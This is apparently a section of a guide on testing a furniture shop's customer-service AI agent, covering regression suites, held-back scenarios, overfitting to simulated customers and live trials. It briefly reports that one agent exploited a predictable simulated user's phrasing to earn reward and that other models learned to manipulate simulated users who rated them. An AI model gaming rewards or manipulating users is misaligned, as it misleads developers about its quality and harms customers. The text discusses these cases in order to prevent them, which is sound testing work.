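### Choosing the scenarios for a retest

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of scenarios that the tester reruns after every change to the agent, its tools or its model. It should cover all the shop's rules, written or not, because a new line about parts could affect how the agent handles a late delivery.

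According to Warne and colleagues, DoorDash can run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes and has over 50 automatic checks. Its developers first write a check for the problem they want to fix and compare its results with human judgments. They then measure the current chatbot's pass rate, change the chatbot and measure again until the rate is high enough. Before release, they run all the other checks to see whether anything has got worse.

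The tester should keep some scenarios away from whoever edits the prompt. Someone who reads the failures, changes a line and runs the same scenarios again will gradually fit the line to those simulated customers. The editor can be told how many of the held-back scenarios fail, but should not see the conversations. If the editor keeps choosing the version with the fewest failures, the prompt will still become somewhat fitted to the held-back scenarios, so the tester should replace them from time to time.

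The suite also needs control cases in which the customer should get a refund because the shop has no part or she has declined one.

Here are some invented results for the new line in the order lookup. Each row covers ten scenarios, each run 20 times, and the last three columns show failures out of 200 runs.

| Scenarios | What counts as a failure | Old agent | New line | Revised line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
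| Part in stock, used while editing | Refund before the offer of a part | 30 | 16 | 15 |
| Part in stock, held back | Refund before the offer of a part | 32 | 21 | 20 |
| No part in stock | Agent refuses or delays the refund | 3 | 24 | 4 |
| Customer declines the part | Agent refuses or delays the refund | 5 | 29 | 6 |

The new line reduced early refunds, although by less on the held-back scenarios. But it also made the agent refuse or delay refunds that customers should have had. The reminder to offer a part appeared even when the stock figure was zero, so the agent asked some customers to wait for parts the shop didn't have. The reminder also stayed in the conversation after a customer had declined a part, so the agent offered the part again. If the tester had run only the first two rows, the shop would have released this version.

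The revised line leaves out the reminder if no part is in stock. Otherwise it reads, "If the item is damaged, offer a part first. If the customer declines it, you may refund." The unnecessary refusals almost disappear, and early refunds stay less frequent.

Ten of the 16 early refunds that remained with the first new line involved the cot, so making the reminder stronger for every customer would be a poor response. The tester should first replay those ten conversations, which might show that the agent treats a broken cot as a danger to a child. The owner may then decide to refund customers with a broken cot at once.

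### Overfitting to one simulated customer

Improvements may also depend on the model that plays the customer. An agent can *overfit* to one simulated customer, which means it does better with that customer without getting better at the job. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards in training than one trained with a more varied user, but did worse when other models played the user. It had apparently learned to exploit the first user's predictable phrasing, for example by prompting it for extra hints.

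*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which models optimised for simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate those users. The furniture shop's owner should therefore not choose between versions by asking simulated customers how satisfied they were.

The evidence comes from training, which adjusts an agent far more often than a person edits a prompt, but editing prompts could cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the simulated Ruth always replies "Oh, I didn't know you had spare legs", the tester may settle on a line that works only with customers who are that easily satisfied.

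Testing the new version with other simulated users is a simple safeguard. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested its trained agents with nine user models that were not used in training. A better training simulator raised the average score from 26.10 to 29.54, and a further change to the training raised it to 31.09. Both improvements appeared with all nine user models, so the agents had probably not just adapted to one simulated customer.

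### From simulation to real customers

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulation to decide which changes to try on real customers. The developers first state what a change should improve and what result would justify a live trial. They then run the old and new versions with the same simulator settings and checks. If the new version meets the standard, some real customers get it while others keep the old one. The paper reports that this made each development cycle 4.8 times faster.

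One search for a cheaper or better model covered 29 configurations and more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points with the winning configuration. The recommendation score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics, did not change significantly.

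An earlier live trial tested a card-support agent that Nubank had improved through simulation against its predecessor. With the new agent, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 4.9 points higher, and the recommendation score was 36.69 points higher. The new agent also handled more kinds of request, so simulation may not account for all of the improvement.

Neither measure shows whether an agent follows the rules, so in a live trial the furniture shop has to count early refunds as well as satisfied customers. It should also run both versions during the same weeks, as *CARE* (2026) did with a customer-service agent for food delivery. Otherwise, a bad batch of tables could make the newer version look worse.

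The shop should keep the old version so that it can go back if the trial goes badly. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose developers use records of real conversations to find which part of the system failed. They make changes cautiously so that they can trace and undo each one.

The tester should also rerun the full test when the developer provides a new model, even if the shop has changed nothing. The rerun should include the version without the rule and a version without the reminder, because the new model may not need the reminder.

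The tester also has to keep the suite up to date with what the shop's customers send. DoorDash bases its scenarios on real support conversations, and the furniture shop can do the same once it has removed personal details. If a customer sends a photograph of furniture with a split leg and writes only "???", and the agent refunds her, the tester can turn this into several scenarios with different items, give some to the person who edits the prompt and hold back the rest.
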